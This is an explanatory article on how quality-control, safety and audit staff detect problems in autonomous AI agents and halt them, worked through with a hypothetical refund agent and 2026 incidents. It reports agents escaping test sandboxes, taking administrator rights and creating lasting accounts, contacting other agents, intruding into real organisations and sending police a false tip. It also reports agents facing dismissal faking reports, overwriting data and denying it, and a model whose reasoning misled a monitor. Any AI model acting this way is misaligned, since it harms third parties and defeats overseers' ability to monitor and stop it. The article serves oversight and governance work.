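# Internal assurance staff and their power to halt autonomous AI operations

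## What do internal assurance staff do, and what counts as halting an AI system?

Internal assurance staff are employees who check whether a company's systems and their safeguards work as they should. They include quality-control reviewers, safety and security staff, and internal auditors. Some companies now run AI agents, which take a series of actions through software tools without a person approving each step. Staff who can check these agents do not necessarily have the power to stop them.

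A hypothetical furniture retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads each customer's complaint, looks up the order, decides whether the company owes money and sends any payment due. It does this about twice a minute, day and night. The head of customer support runs the agent. She wrote its instructions, set its spending limit and is responsible for its results. Each morning, a quality-control reviewer checks fifty of the previous day's refunds against the refund policy. A small safety team watches for fraud, customers who trick the agent and unusual use of its tools, and one member is always on call for alerts. Once a year, an internal auditor tests whether the sampling and alerts would catch a serious fault, and reports directly to the board of directors rather than to anyone in customer support.

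### The staff roles and the three lines model

Quality control is the most routine of these jobs. ISO 9000, the international standard for quality management vocabulary, defined it in 2015 as the part of quality management "focused on fulfilling quality requirements", and the US standards institute NIST repeats that wording in its *Quality Control* entry. For an AI agent, this means checking samples of what the system wrote or did against a standard. Sampling can miss faults, however. The retailer's agent makes some 2,880 refunds a day. If a fault spoils one in a hundred, a random sample of fifty has about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^50) of including a bad one. A reviewer who checked fifty refunds each morning would find nothing on most days, although the agent was making about 29 bad refunds a day.

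Safety staff assess and monitor the harm a system could do and respond to incidents. This group includes security responders. An agent might issue a refund that follows the policy but still worry the safety team, for example by opening other customers' records while processing it.

"Internal audit" is the term most likely to mislead, because people also use it for any audit that a company carries out on itself. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) uses it only for a team that is organisationally independent of senior management, continually assesses how well the company manages risk, and reports to the board. An employee who looks for ways to misuse an unreleased model and reports them to the research lead is doing internal audit only in the broader sense. Schuett writes that internal auditors "supervise the supervisors". The chief risk officer tells the board how large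 the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report.

Most listed companies have an internal audit team. In 2023, Schuett found no public sign of one at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues reported that outside specialists tested particular model capabilities and safeguards, but that there was little evidence of anyone providing assurance over the developers' governance and organisational controls as a whole.

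The three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international standard-setting body, is the usual description of how these jobs fit together. The current version appeared on 8 July 2026 and replaced an earlier position paper, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*. The first line is management, which owns the risks and designs and operates the processes and controls. Second-line roles provide specialised expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. Internal audit is the third line and gives independent assurance that the rest works. It may also advise, but it takes on no management responsibility or decision-making authority, according to the summary in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

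At the retailer, the head of customer support is clearly first line and the auditor third. The reviewer and the safety team are second line, or mostly so. The model's 2013 version listed security, quality and inspection as examples of second-line functions, but the 2026 version gives no examples. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, the risk-management commentator Norman Marks objects that the new wording would count almost anyone who gives expert support as second line. He also objects that an information security team fits two lines, because it operates its own controls and monitors other people's. He doubts that the model changes any decision a board would make.

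His objection matters for halting. A responder who reads an agent's alerts is doing second-line work, but if the same responder cuts off the agent's access to payments an hour later, that is operating a control, which is first-line work. The second line's four tasks (expertise, support, monitoring, challenge) do not include giving orders, and internal audit is barred from making management decisions, which would seem to keep it from ordering a halt at all. So a company that wants its assurance staff to be able to stop a system has to grant them that power separately.

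The lines don't automatically share what they know, either. IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) reports a Wolters Kluwer survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals. In that survey, 60 per cent of organisations had not begun to integrate the work of their assurance functions or were at an early stage, and only 9 per cent had a mature arrangement.

### Advising, vetoing, halting and retiring

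People speak of "stopping" an AI system when they mean quite different acts.

| Act | What happens | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Someone tells a decision-maker that the system ought to stop. It runs on until the decision-maker acts. | The reviewer emails the head of support that refunds look too generous. |
| Vetoing a release | Someone with the right to refuse prevents a launch. | The safety team turns down a new version of the agent before any customer meets it. |
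| Halting | Someone interrupts a running system, wholly or in part, and can restart it later. | The on-call responder suspends all refunds above £200. |
| Shutting down for good | The company retires the system and does not intend to bring it back. | The retailer removes the agent and hires clerks. |

A halt can be partial. The retailer could remove the agent's access to payments but let it keep answering questions, or let it finish open cases but accept no new ones. An abrupt stop has risks. For example, if the agent has sent a payment but not yet marked the order as refunded, it may pay again after a restart. Engineers therefore aim for a safe state, in which the halted system does no further harm and leaves no dangerous half-finished work.

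Release vetoes and halts are easy to confuse. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper about control over the most capable AI systems, gives an older example of each. Before a rocket launch, every station reports in turn, and each has a release veto because a single "no-go" keeps the rocket on the ground. On a Toyota production line, any worker can order a halt by pulling a cord, which stops a factory that is already running.

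The paper's own proposals lean towards the veto. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor inside each leading AI company, with power to stop the company from starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or allowing agents to operate outside a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). These vetoes all apply before an activity begins, so a company could respect them and still have nobody entitled to interrupt an agent that went wrong on its tenth day of approved work. A release veto also does not cover a model that the company uses only internally, and Gomez and colleagues note that the risks of internal use before launch remain largely outside the scope of external assurance.

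Permanently retiring an AI system can be difficult. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall the copies. At companies that deploy AI, agents keep running after the people who set them up have moved on. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of organisations found agents that nobody had approved, and only one in five had a process for retiring agents. A vendor of control tools or its contractors produced the survey, and Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the figures as rough.

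### Ability, authority and control

Stop authority is the recognised right to order a halt without first getting someone else's consent. A person can hold it without having the technical means to carry out the order. Someone at the retailer can nearly always cut the agent off. For instance, an engineer can revoke the digital key the agent uses to send payments, but she may have no right to do so on her own judgement. The head of customer support has that right, but at three in the morning she can't revoke the key and doesn't know that anything is wrong.

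Rosenbacke and colleagues draw the same distinction. Technical control concerns whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system, while institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should. They point out that Anthropic's published rules for its Claude models prohibit resisting shutdown, as does a draft code that Microsoft AI released in September 2026. Such rules bear on technical control, but they do not settle which employee has the power to halt a system or who is accountable for not halting it.

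The paper's definition of control covers both the work of internal assurance staff and the halting of an AI system. It defines control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and prevent, interrupt or constrain the action while doing so can still change the outcome. The same people must also be accountable if they fail to use that capacity when they should.

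By this standard, the retailer's reviewer has part of control, since he detects faults and can challenge them but can only recommend a halt. The engineer with the key has another part. Accountability, the least obvious element, guards against delay, since a manager who will hear complaints only if she halts the agent has good reason to wait. Time matters because the retailer can ask for a mistaken refund back but cannot undo the disclosure of a customer's home address to a stranger. Where an action is irreversible, Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise control only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand.

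Auditors use "control" in a narrower sense. The IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines a control as any action by management, the board or others to manage risk and make the organisation more likely to meet its objectives. A spending limit and a working off switch are both controls in this sense. A company can have dozens of controls and still lack control as Rosenbacke and colleagues define it, if nobody has both the authority and the information to use them in time.

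The paper's definition is a proposal for how organisations ought to work, and the paper does not test it on companies. The paper concedes that the governance theories behind its measures do not establish that the measures will succeed, and three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends. The definition is still useful as a checklist, since an organisation can lack any one of the listed elements while having the others. The paper also sensibly treats a stop authority that no one has ever used or tested as a mere claim. It rejects the number of stops as a score, since frequent halts may come from vigilant staff or from poor controls earlier in the process.

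### What autonomy does to delay

A clerk who handles refunds by hand can pause over a strange case and ask a colleague, so some human judgement goes into every payment. An agent acts between human checks. While people are still noticing a fault, discussing it or looking for the right manager, the agent completes further actions. A rough formula for the number of bad actions is

N = r × (t_notice + t_decide + t_stop),

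where r is the rate of bad actions and the three times are how long staff take to notice the fault, to get a decision and to make the halt take effect.

Suppose a software update at six in the evening makes the retailer's agent pay every refund twice. The reviewer finds the fault at nine the next morning, after fifteen hours and about 1,800 double payments. If he then needs three hours to reach someone with the authority to order a halt, the agent makes about 360 more. A faster off switch would prevent almost none of the loss, because nearly all of it builds up while the company is noticing the fault and deciding to halt the agent. If the company doubled the agent's workload without shortening those delays, the loss would double.

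Some systems act too fast for any of this to help. Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that letting a system run faster than people can respond is itself a decision to give up control. They say a company should make that decision in advance, with two people's agreement, or not at all. It can also take people a long time to understand a problem. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from agents, but they understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

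Traditional annual internal audits are slower than both the agent and its developers. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models appeared roughly every 110 days, so one audit cycle would span about three releases. An auditor working at that pace will not catch the double payments overnight, but she can check beforehand whether the reviewer would know whom to call.

### Where the evidence of 2026 comes from

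Much of what became public in 2026 about agents that exceeded their limits concerns agents under test or at work inside AI companies, and less concerns agents in production, which do real work for customers or for the company itself. That summer, OpenAI agents in internal training and cybersecurity evaluations compromised systems at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside contractor's test environment and gained unauthorised access to the production systems of real organisations. In all these cases, the agents reached real systems even though their developers intended only to test them.

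Rosenbacke and colleagues expect harm to occur first in the companies that deploy AI, such as hospitals and factories, but the incidents they recount come from developers, so the evidence applies only partly to deployers. Cybersecurity evaluations instruct agents to break into computer systems, and a refund agent has no such instruction, so the test incidents may overstate how often a production agent would misbehave in that way. They may also understate how hard it is to stop a production agent. A developer that halts an evaluation loses some results and research time, whereas a retailer that halts its refund agent leaves customers waiting for money it owes them.

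## What can quality-control, safety and audit staff each do while a system runs?

The three lines model does not specify what assurance staff may order, so each company has to decide. The table shows one workable arrangement for the furniture retailer and its refund agent.

| | What they observe | How often | What they may order | What they may only recommend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-control reviewer | A sample of finished refunds | Every morning | Holding unpaid refunds; human approval for one class of refund | Halting the whole agent |
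| Safety team | Alerts about the agent's actions and tools | Continuously | Removing a tool, suspending the agent, calling an incident | Redesigning or retiring the agent |
| Internal auditor | Records, procedures and drills | Once a year and after incidents | Access to records and people | A halt, or any change to the agent |

### Quality control: what a sample can catch

The reviewer needs an acceptance limit, the number of errors in his sample at which he stops treating the day as normal. Suppose the retailer raises his daily sample from 50 refunds to 200. About 1 per cent of refunds are normally wrong, mostly by small amounts, and the retailer tolerates that. The reviewer raises an alarm if he finds six or more errors.

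On a normal day he should expect two errors, but chance will sometimes give him more. If every refund has the same probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, the number of errors X in his sample follows a binomial distribution:

P(X ≥ 6) = 1 − Σ C(200, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(200 − k), summed over k = 0 to 5,

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to pick k refunds out of 200. With p = 0.01, the probabilities of finding zero, one, two, three, four and five errors are 0.134, 0.271, 0.272, 0.181, 0.090 and 0.036. They add up to 0.984, so he raises a false alarm on about 1.6 per cent of days, or six times a year. If a fault pushes the error rate up to 4 per cent, the same six terms add up to only 0.186, and he catches the fault on about 81 per cent of days. He would miss it two days running only about 3 per cent of the time.

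Smaller faults are harder to catch. If the error rate only doubles, to 2 per cent, he raises the alarm on 21 per cent of days. The fault runs for nearly five days on average before he notices, and the agent makes about 135 extra bad refunds. A larger sample would help him notice sooner, but the retailer has to pay someone to check it.

| Refunds checked per day | Alarm at | False alarms (1% errors) | Catches a rise to 2% | Catches a rise to 4% |
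|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 errors | 1.6% of days | 21% of days | 81% of days |
| 400 | 9 errors | 2.1% | 41% | 98% |
| 400 | 10 errors | 0.8% | 28% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 18 errors | 1.4% | 71% | over 99.9% |

If the retailer mainly fears large faults, 400 checks are plenty, but to catch a doubling on most days it has to check about a thousand refunds, more than a third of everything the agent does.

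The calculation assumes that the normal error rate is constant. If errors usually reach 2 per cent during a sale because orders are more complicated, the reviewer will raise a false alarm on about a fifth of sale days. Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare disasters. If the agent makes one catastrophic refund among the day's 2,880, a sample of 200 has a 7 per cent chance of including it. A reviewer who looks only at refunds also won't see which customer records the agent opened.

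When the count reaches six, a factory inspector would hold the batch, and in some industries the law gives a quality unit that right. The refund agent's reviewer has no batch to hold, because the agent pays at once. The retailer could create batches by queuing each day's payments until the reviewer finishes his sample the next morning. Customers would then wait a day for their money, and longer on about six mornings a year because of a false alarm.

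The other option is forced human approval, in which the agent prepares a refund and a clerk releases it. At two minutes each, a full day's refunds would take 96 hours of clerks' time, so the retailer would require approval only for the kind of refund in which the errors appeared. If the reviewer thinks the whole agent should stop, he has to persuade the safety team or the head of customer support.

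Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes something close to a batch hold, but in training rather than in production. Developers train models partly on large sets of practice tasks, called environments, that reward the model for success. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and in April it froze all changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use, for faults ranging from broken tasks to rewards a model could win by cheating, and fixed them before reinstating them.

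According to the same account, human reviewers in some cases dismissed correct flags as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The sampling arithmetic doesn't account for this kind of mistake. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. The retailer's limit of six errors could fail in the same way, because it has no effect if the reviewer wrongly dismisses the sixth error.

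### Safety staff: watching, restricting and calling an incident

Safety staff can act while the agent is working because monitoring software shows them its actions as they happen. The software can apply a fixed rule, such as a limit of three refunds per bank card per day, or use a classifier, a model that sorts activity into acceptable and suspicious. After Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during tests, the company deployed a classifier that detects unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a human.

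OpenAI's new tools leave people a little more time. According to Fortune (2026), they should alert the safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the activity automatically if nobody can resolve the alert in that time. In that half hour, the retailer's agent would make about sixty refunds.

Most alerts are harmless, so the main work is triage. Suppose the retailer's monitor wrongly flags one refund in 200, and a real attack happens once a month. The on-call responder gets about 14 false alerts a day, or more than 400 for each real attack. She can't investigate them all thoroughly, so for each one she has to judge whether harm is continuing, whether the company can undo it, and what smallest restriction would stop it. She might block refunds to newly added bank accounts, remove the payment tool, or suspend the agent. A narrow, short restriction does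 little harm if it is mistaken, which is a good reason to let her impose one without asking anyone.

If the problem is serious, she declares an incident. At the retailer, this puts one named person in charge, obliges engineers to help and stops the routine deletion of records. Preserving records is easy to forget. Gomez and colleagues give a sample audit finding in which a company's standard retention rules had deleted key data before anyone investigated.

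Monitors can also miss unsafe behaviour. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had disclosed in July, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the classifiers that guard autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two of the three. Its new chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of unsafe intent, would have missed the incident that worried the company most. In that run, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true and detected no real harm. The test conditions were favourable, because Anthropic built the new monitors after the incidents and knew what they had to catch.

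The safety team can only recommend that the retailer redesign or retire the agent. The head of customer support makes those decisions, because she is responsible for the customers who would have to wait while clerks took over.

### Internal audit: testing the stop and looking back

An internal auditor tests the people and controls that watch the agent, rather than watching it herself. She checks whether a control is well designed, and then whether it works in practice. At the retailer, she can judge the design by reading the halt procedure. To test it in practice, she might ring the on-call number at three in the morning, ask the responder to suspend refunds on a test copy of the agent, time how long the suspension takes, and look for half-finished payments.

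Schuett suggests that auditors ask an engineer to break a policy and see whether anyone catches it. In their sample audit plan, Gomez and colleagues allow 80 days to review a company's incident response, including the results of rehearsals and the means of containing a model or rolling it back. They allow this much time partly because, they say, nobody has yet tested that capability.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that simple tests of this kind might have caught. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should have blocked help with biological weapons did not run on those chats. A tester who sent a forbidden request by the contractors' route and received an answer would probably have exposed the lapse.

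Auditors also look back through records, and Anthropic's search of its own cybersecurity evaluations is a detailed recent example. Anthropic carried out the search with Irregular, the outside company that had built the faulty test environment, so it was not an independent audit. In these evaluations, a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

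According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review of evaluation runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations that day, as soon as it found transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three intrusions, involving six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. Four of those six runs were against the same organisation. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

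Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random 1 per cent sample would have had a 6 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^6) of including any of them. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact, although it monitored some high-risk evaluations live. Sampling that would suit the retailer's small pricing errors would very likely miss events this rare.

Even the full search was incomplete, because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set of them. Anthropic noticed this in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude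 reviewed those. This search found the same four intrusions and nothing else as severe. The result is somewhat reassuring, although the people who designed the search already knew what the four intrusions looked like.

Reviewing past activity is also slow. About seven months passed between the January intrusion and its discovery. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that the earliest intrusion then known had gone unnoticed for roughly three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. Later findings give that criticism some support. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide on 18 July, and that Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September. The police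 had flagged the tip as spam, so it did little harm, but they called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These searches came too late to interrupt the runs behind the four intrusions. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which was long enough for a responder with a working alert to step in, but an auditor reads the records months later. An auditor can still make the next run safer and ask why nobody received an alert.

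### The case for an audit team at an AI developer

Schuett argues for internal audit partly because many board directors work part-time and depend on senior managers for their information. A head of research whose career would benefit from a launch may play down its risks. An independent auditor gives the directors a separate account and can also receive complaints from staff. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, while the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up.

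He proposes that a developer start with a head of audit and two full-time auditors, and add one to three more over the next two years. Each investigation would take perhaps two to four weeks. A team that size could not read 481 million transcripts, but it could check how the company had searched them, which might have turned up the missing set before August.

In a survey of 51 experts that Schuett cites, 86 per cent agreed that developers of this kind should have an internal audit team. His case that such a team would work is plausible, but it rests more on reasoning about incentives than on results. He found no studies of internal audit's effectiveness at AI companies, and he admits that the benefits found elsewhere, such as better financial performance and fraud prevention, are not the ones he claims for it. He also expects that audits could delay releases. If auditors had found flaws in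 the risk assessments for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, its release might have slipped by further weeks or months. And a team achieves little if its members lack the skill to find faults or the courage to report them.

In Gomez and colleagues' account, audit staff get their mandate from the board, which approves a plan of audits that the head of audit proposes. They distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. A model audit might test whether classifiers block dangerous requests. A system audit tests whether monitoring produces useful alerts and whether responders can contain a problem under real conditions. A governance audit examines who may make decisions, who must be told about a problem and who can override whom.

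To know whether it can halt an agent, a company needs both the system audit and the governance audit. Gomez and colleagues point to Equifax, the credit-reporting company that hackers breached in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and incident policies but had not patched known vulnerabilities. An AI company could similarly have a good halt policy even though nobody on the night shift knows how to revoke a payment key.

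The skills an audit needs depend on its scope. Model audits need AI safety specialists, who are scarce. System audits mostly need ordinary IT and security auditing skills, and governance audits rely on interviews and documents. A developer can therefore probably have its halt procedure tested without competing for AI safety specialists.

Choosing between in-house auditors and an outside firm is harder. In-house auditors know the company and keep sensitive information inside it, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An engineer who moves from the safety team to audit needs a cooling-off period before auditing controls she helped design. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but the company must share sensitive information with it, and a firm that also sells consultancy has a conflict of interest. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of audit who brings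 in specialists as needed. A company can also change its arrangement over time. Monzo, a British bank, began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

Outside reviewers' terms matter as much as who employs them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the section for METR from Anthropic's internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions, but the review's independence still depended partly on Anthropic's restraint. The newer terms are better. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They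 may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, but these terms give them no power to halt a system.

Because an annual audit is slow, Gomez and colleagues also propose six-to-eight-week reviews after an incident and continuous auditing, in which software tests controls all the time. At the retailer, a script could send a fake alert at a random hour each week and record how long the responder took to answer. Someone would then have to check the script, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge this regress.

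### Can an auditor trigger a halt and stay independent?

Suppose the retailer's auditor finds that the control for suspending refunds has not worked for a month. The main objection to her halting the agent herself is that next year she has to judge how well the retailer handles halts, and she would have a reason to defend her own. She would also be making a decision that belongs to management, about customers she does not serve. Schuett wants auditors to hold no other role in the company, partly to avoid such conflicts.

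An auditor's finding can lead other people to halt the system, so defenders of audit can reply that she doesn't need to give the order herself. In Schuett's blueprint, a head of audit who concludes that senior management is accepting too much risk first discusses it with them. If that fails, she must take the matter to the board, which can replace the chief executive. Because the board makes the decision, she can still audit the result. But directors may take days to meet, while the agent keeps making 2,880 refunds a day.

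The retailer could save that time by agreeing on the trigger in advance. The head of customer support signs a rule that if the suspension control fails a test, the on-call responder removes the agent's access to payments until the control passes. The auditor reports the failed test, and the responder acts within minutes. The head of support remains responsible for the decision because she made it when she signed the rule. The auditor should not draft the rule, since she will audit it later.

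This works best when the trigger is a plain fact, such as a failed test, because the auditor then has less room to soften the finding. If the rule instead suspended payments whenever she rated the controls "inadequate", her rating would in effect be an order to stop payments. She might choose a milder rating, knowing that a harsh one could leave thousands of customers waiting.

In an emergency, however, the auditor should not wait for the board. If she sees in the payment records that the agent is paying every customer twice, she should call the responder, as any other employee would. Using a right that every employee has does not make her head of customer support, just as pulling the cord does not make a Toyota worker the factory's manager. If nobody answers and she suspends the agent herself, she loses some independence, but the retailer can limit the damage by asking another auditor or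 an outsider to review that halt. The remaining loss seems worth accepting to prevent a night of double payments.

Anthropic's July review shows that a company can stop work within a day of a worrying finding. It is weaker evidence about independent auditors, because the company was examining itself and the work it stopped was testing. The objection is therefore a good reason not to give auditors standing command of daily operations, but it doesn't rule out letting their findings trigger a halt. The halt still depends on the person who receives the finding acting on it. If that person ignores the failed test, the auditor can only go to the board, and the agent keeps paying refunds in the meantime.

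## What access do they need to see what a system is doing and to stop it?

A responder who receives an alert has to find out what the agent has done, and then she needs a control that stops it.

Suppose the furniture retailer now runs fifty agents instead of one. Some handle refunds, others order stock or answer complaints, and each takes about two actions a minute. At ten past two one afternoon, the on-call responder gets an alert that a refund agent has opened 90 customer records in an hour but handled only 20 refunds.

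### The evidence a responder needs

The action log shows her everything the agent did, in order and with times. The tool calls, which are the exact requests it sent to other software and the replies it got, show whether it copied addresses out of the records or only checked order numbers. The agent's written reasoning may show why it opened the records. Its configuration (instructions, permissions, model version and network settings) determines what else it could reach. In the incident records, she may find a similar alert from March that was caused by a product recall. The engineer who changed the agent's instructions at noon may be able to explain the activity in a minute.

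Internal assurance staff need to see a system's actual configuration because people's descriptions of it can be wrong. The prompts in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, for example, described internet access incorrectly.

The responder also needs the raw records, because monitors miss things and she can't look for what they missed if she sees only the alerts. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time.

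### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can destroy the evidence for halting it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous systems, describes an experiment in which financial AI agents that faced dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and then denied having done so. Perez cautions that staged tests like this show that the behaviour is possible, not that it is common. Even a well-behaved agent can destroy evidence, for instance by deleting last month's logs when someone asks it to free up disk space.

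A model cannot send a payment by itself. It produces a request, and an ordinary program that has access to the necessary account carries it out. The company can have that program write the log and store it where the agent has no permission to change it. At the retailer, the payment service keeps its own list of refunds. If the agent reports 40 refunds and the payment service lists 43, the responder knows to investigate the difference.

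Engineers can also make tampering detectable. Each log entry e_i gets a fingerprint

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i),

where H is a function that turns any text into a short code, and h_(i−1) is the fingerprint of the entry before. If anyone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Somebody who controlled the whole log could recalculate the entire chain, so the company should keep the latest fingerprint on a separate system. The chain exposes an alteration but does not recover the original entry, which takes a second copy. It is also no help with actions that nobody logged.

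Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave its agents access to Artifactory, a service from which they could install software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation obtained administrator rights over Artifactory on 26 June 2026, created a lasting user account there and installed plugins that ran their commands. An administrator can often change a service's records, so those records may be unreliable after such a breach, and investigators also need evidence from other systems.

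The other weakness was that many research workloads used the same Artifactory credential (a password or digital key). If fifty agents log in under one name, a responder may not be able to tell from the log which one acted. Giving each agent its own credential lets her identify which one acted and block it without blocking the rest.

### What staff lose when written reasoning becomes less informative

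On 12 May 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. In an action log, the note would look like a small file written to a package service. The agent's reasoning showed that it was trying to contact other agents, which most agents were not supposed to be able to do.

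An agent's reasoning also helps investigators establish why it acted. METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, which examined the July attack together, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the software that scored them, not to steal the answers. A list of commands would rarely be enough to establish this. Outsiders also need the reasoning to check a company's account. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticises OpenAI's report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning, whereas METR's report does quote it.

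When a model's reasoning becomes shorter, vaguer or less faithful to what it does, staff lose the chance to notice a plan before the agent carries it out. They then have to infer the agent's purpose from its actions, which takes longer, and some of those actions may already be harmful. The refund agent's access to 90 records could be a clumsy search for one customer or the start of a theft. The responder might decide in two minutes if she can read the agent's reasoning, but otherwise she may have to wait to see what it does with the addresses.

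Readable reasoning can also mislead, as it did when Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that a real network was a simulation. Perez notes that researchers regard such reasoning as fragile evidence that may disappear, so making a halt depend on it seems unwise. A rule such as "suspend any agent that opens more than three records per refund" works whether or not anyone can follow the agent's reasoning.

### How much auditors and outside evaluators may see

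Internal auditors claim more access than anyone else in the company. Under the IIA's professional standards, as Gomez and colleagues summarise them, auditors should have unrestricted access to the data, records, systems, property and people they need. Without that access, the retailer's auditor might have to ask the head of customer support for logs, and she would see only what the head of support chose to send.

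An auditor can judge the design of a halt from organisation charts, policies and procedures, but to judge how it works in practice she also needs interviews, incident records and the technical logs. Gomez and colleagues cite audits connected with the Boeing 737 MAX, in which auditors who examined daily practice found that people systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

At an AI developer, unrestricted access would include the model's weights, which a thief could use to do catastrophic harm. Gomez and colleagues suggest forms of partial access, such as tiered access, monitored sessions with a time limit, and clean rooms, where an auditor can inspect sensitive material but not take it away. OpenAI similarly let Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, read the internal reasoning of o3 and o4-mini for a limited time and at a limited rate. If a company still withholds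 technical evidence, Gomez and colleagues say, the auditor should offer only limited assurance and explain how the gap affects her conclusions.

An auditor who wants to know whether staff can halt an agent rarely needs the model's weights. She would learn more from logs, permission settings, drill results and an hour with the night shift. The security objection to granting access is therefore weaker here than it is for audits of the model itself.

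Outside evaluators have usually had narrower access. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5, which are saved versions of the unfinished model. Testers can use a checkpoint to measure what the model can do, but they can't use it to find out what the company's own agents have done or whether anyone responded to an alert.

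In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI developers, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to doing so. Anthropic, for example, has granted METR employee-level access. How much such a promise helps evaluators halt a system depends on whether they can open the logs themselves, question engineers freely and see alerts as they arrive. Perez wants the law to guarantee evaluators access to the evidence that would justify a stop, because a company can withdraw a voluntary promise.

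### From disabling one tool to withdrawing the model

A responder who decides a halt is needed can choose among options that differ greatly in how much they stop. In the table below, a workload is a group of agents or programs running for one job, such as all the refund agents or one evaluation.

| Halt | What keeps running | What a safe state requires |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one tool | The agent, with its other tools | Settling unfinished requests to the tool; closing other routes to the same result |
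| Revoke credentials | The agent's program, and any access it has under other credentials | Removing accounts and keys that the agent created |
| Freeze one agent | The other agents, and tasks it has passed to them | Saving its memory and queue; keeping the faulty task away from other agents |
| Stop a workload | Other workloads and shared services | Finishing or reversing open tasks; checking files the agents left behind |
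| Cut the network | Programs on both sides of the cut | A separate connection for responders and logs |
| Withdraw the model | Programs that relied on it, and requests already sent | A substitute for people who depend on it |

**Disabling a tool** is quick and does little harm, but Perez warns that the agent's program may retry, substitute another tool or take a different route. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then reached it by exploiting Artifactory. If the retailer's responder wants to keep the refund agent away from customer records, she should remove its search tool and also block its access at the database.

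Revoking an agent's credentials cuts off its access to every system that requires them. MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that works this way. Axios reports that an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is the vendor's own claim.

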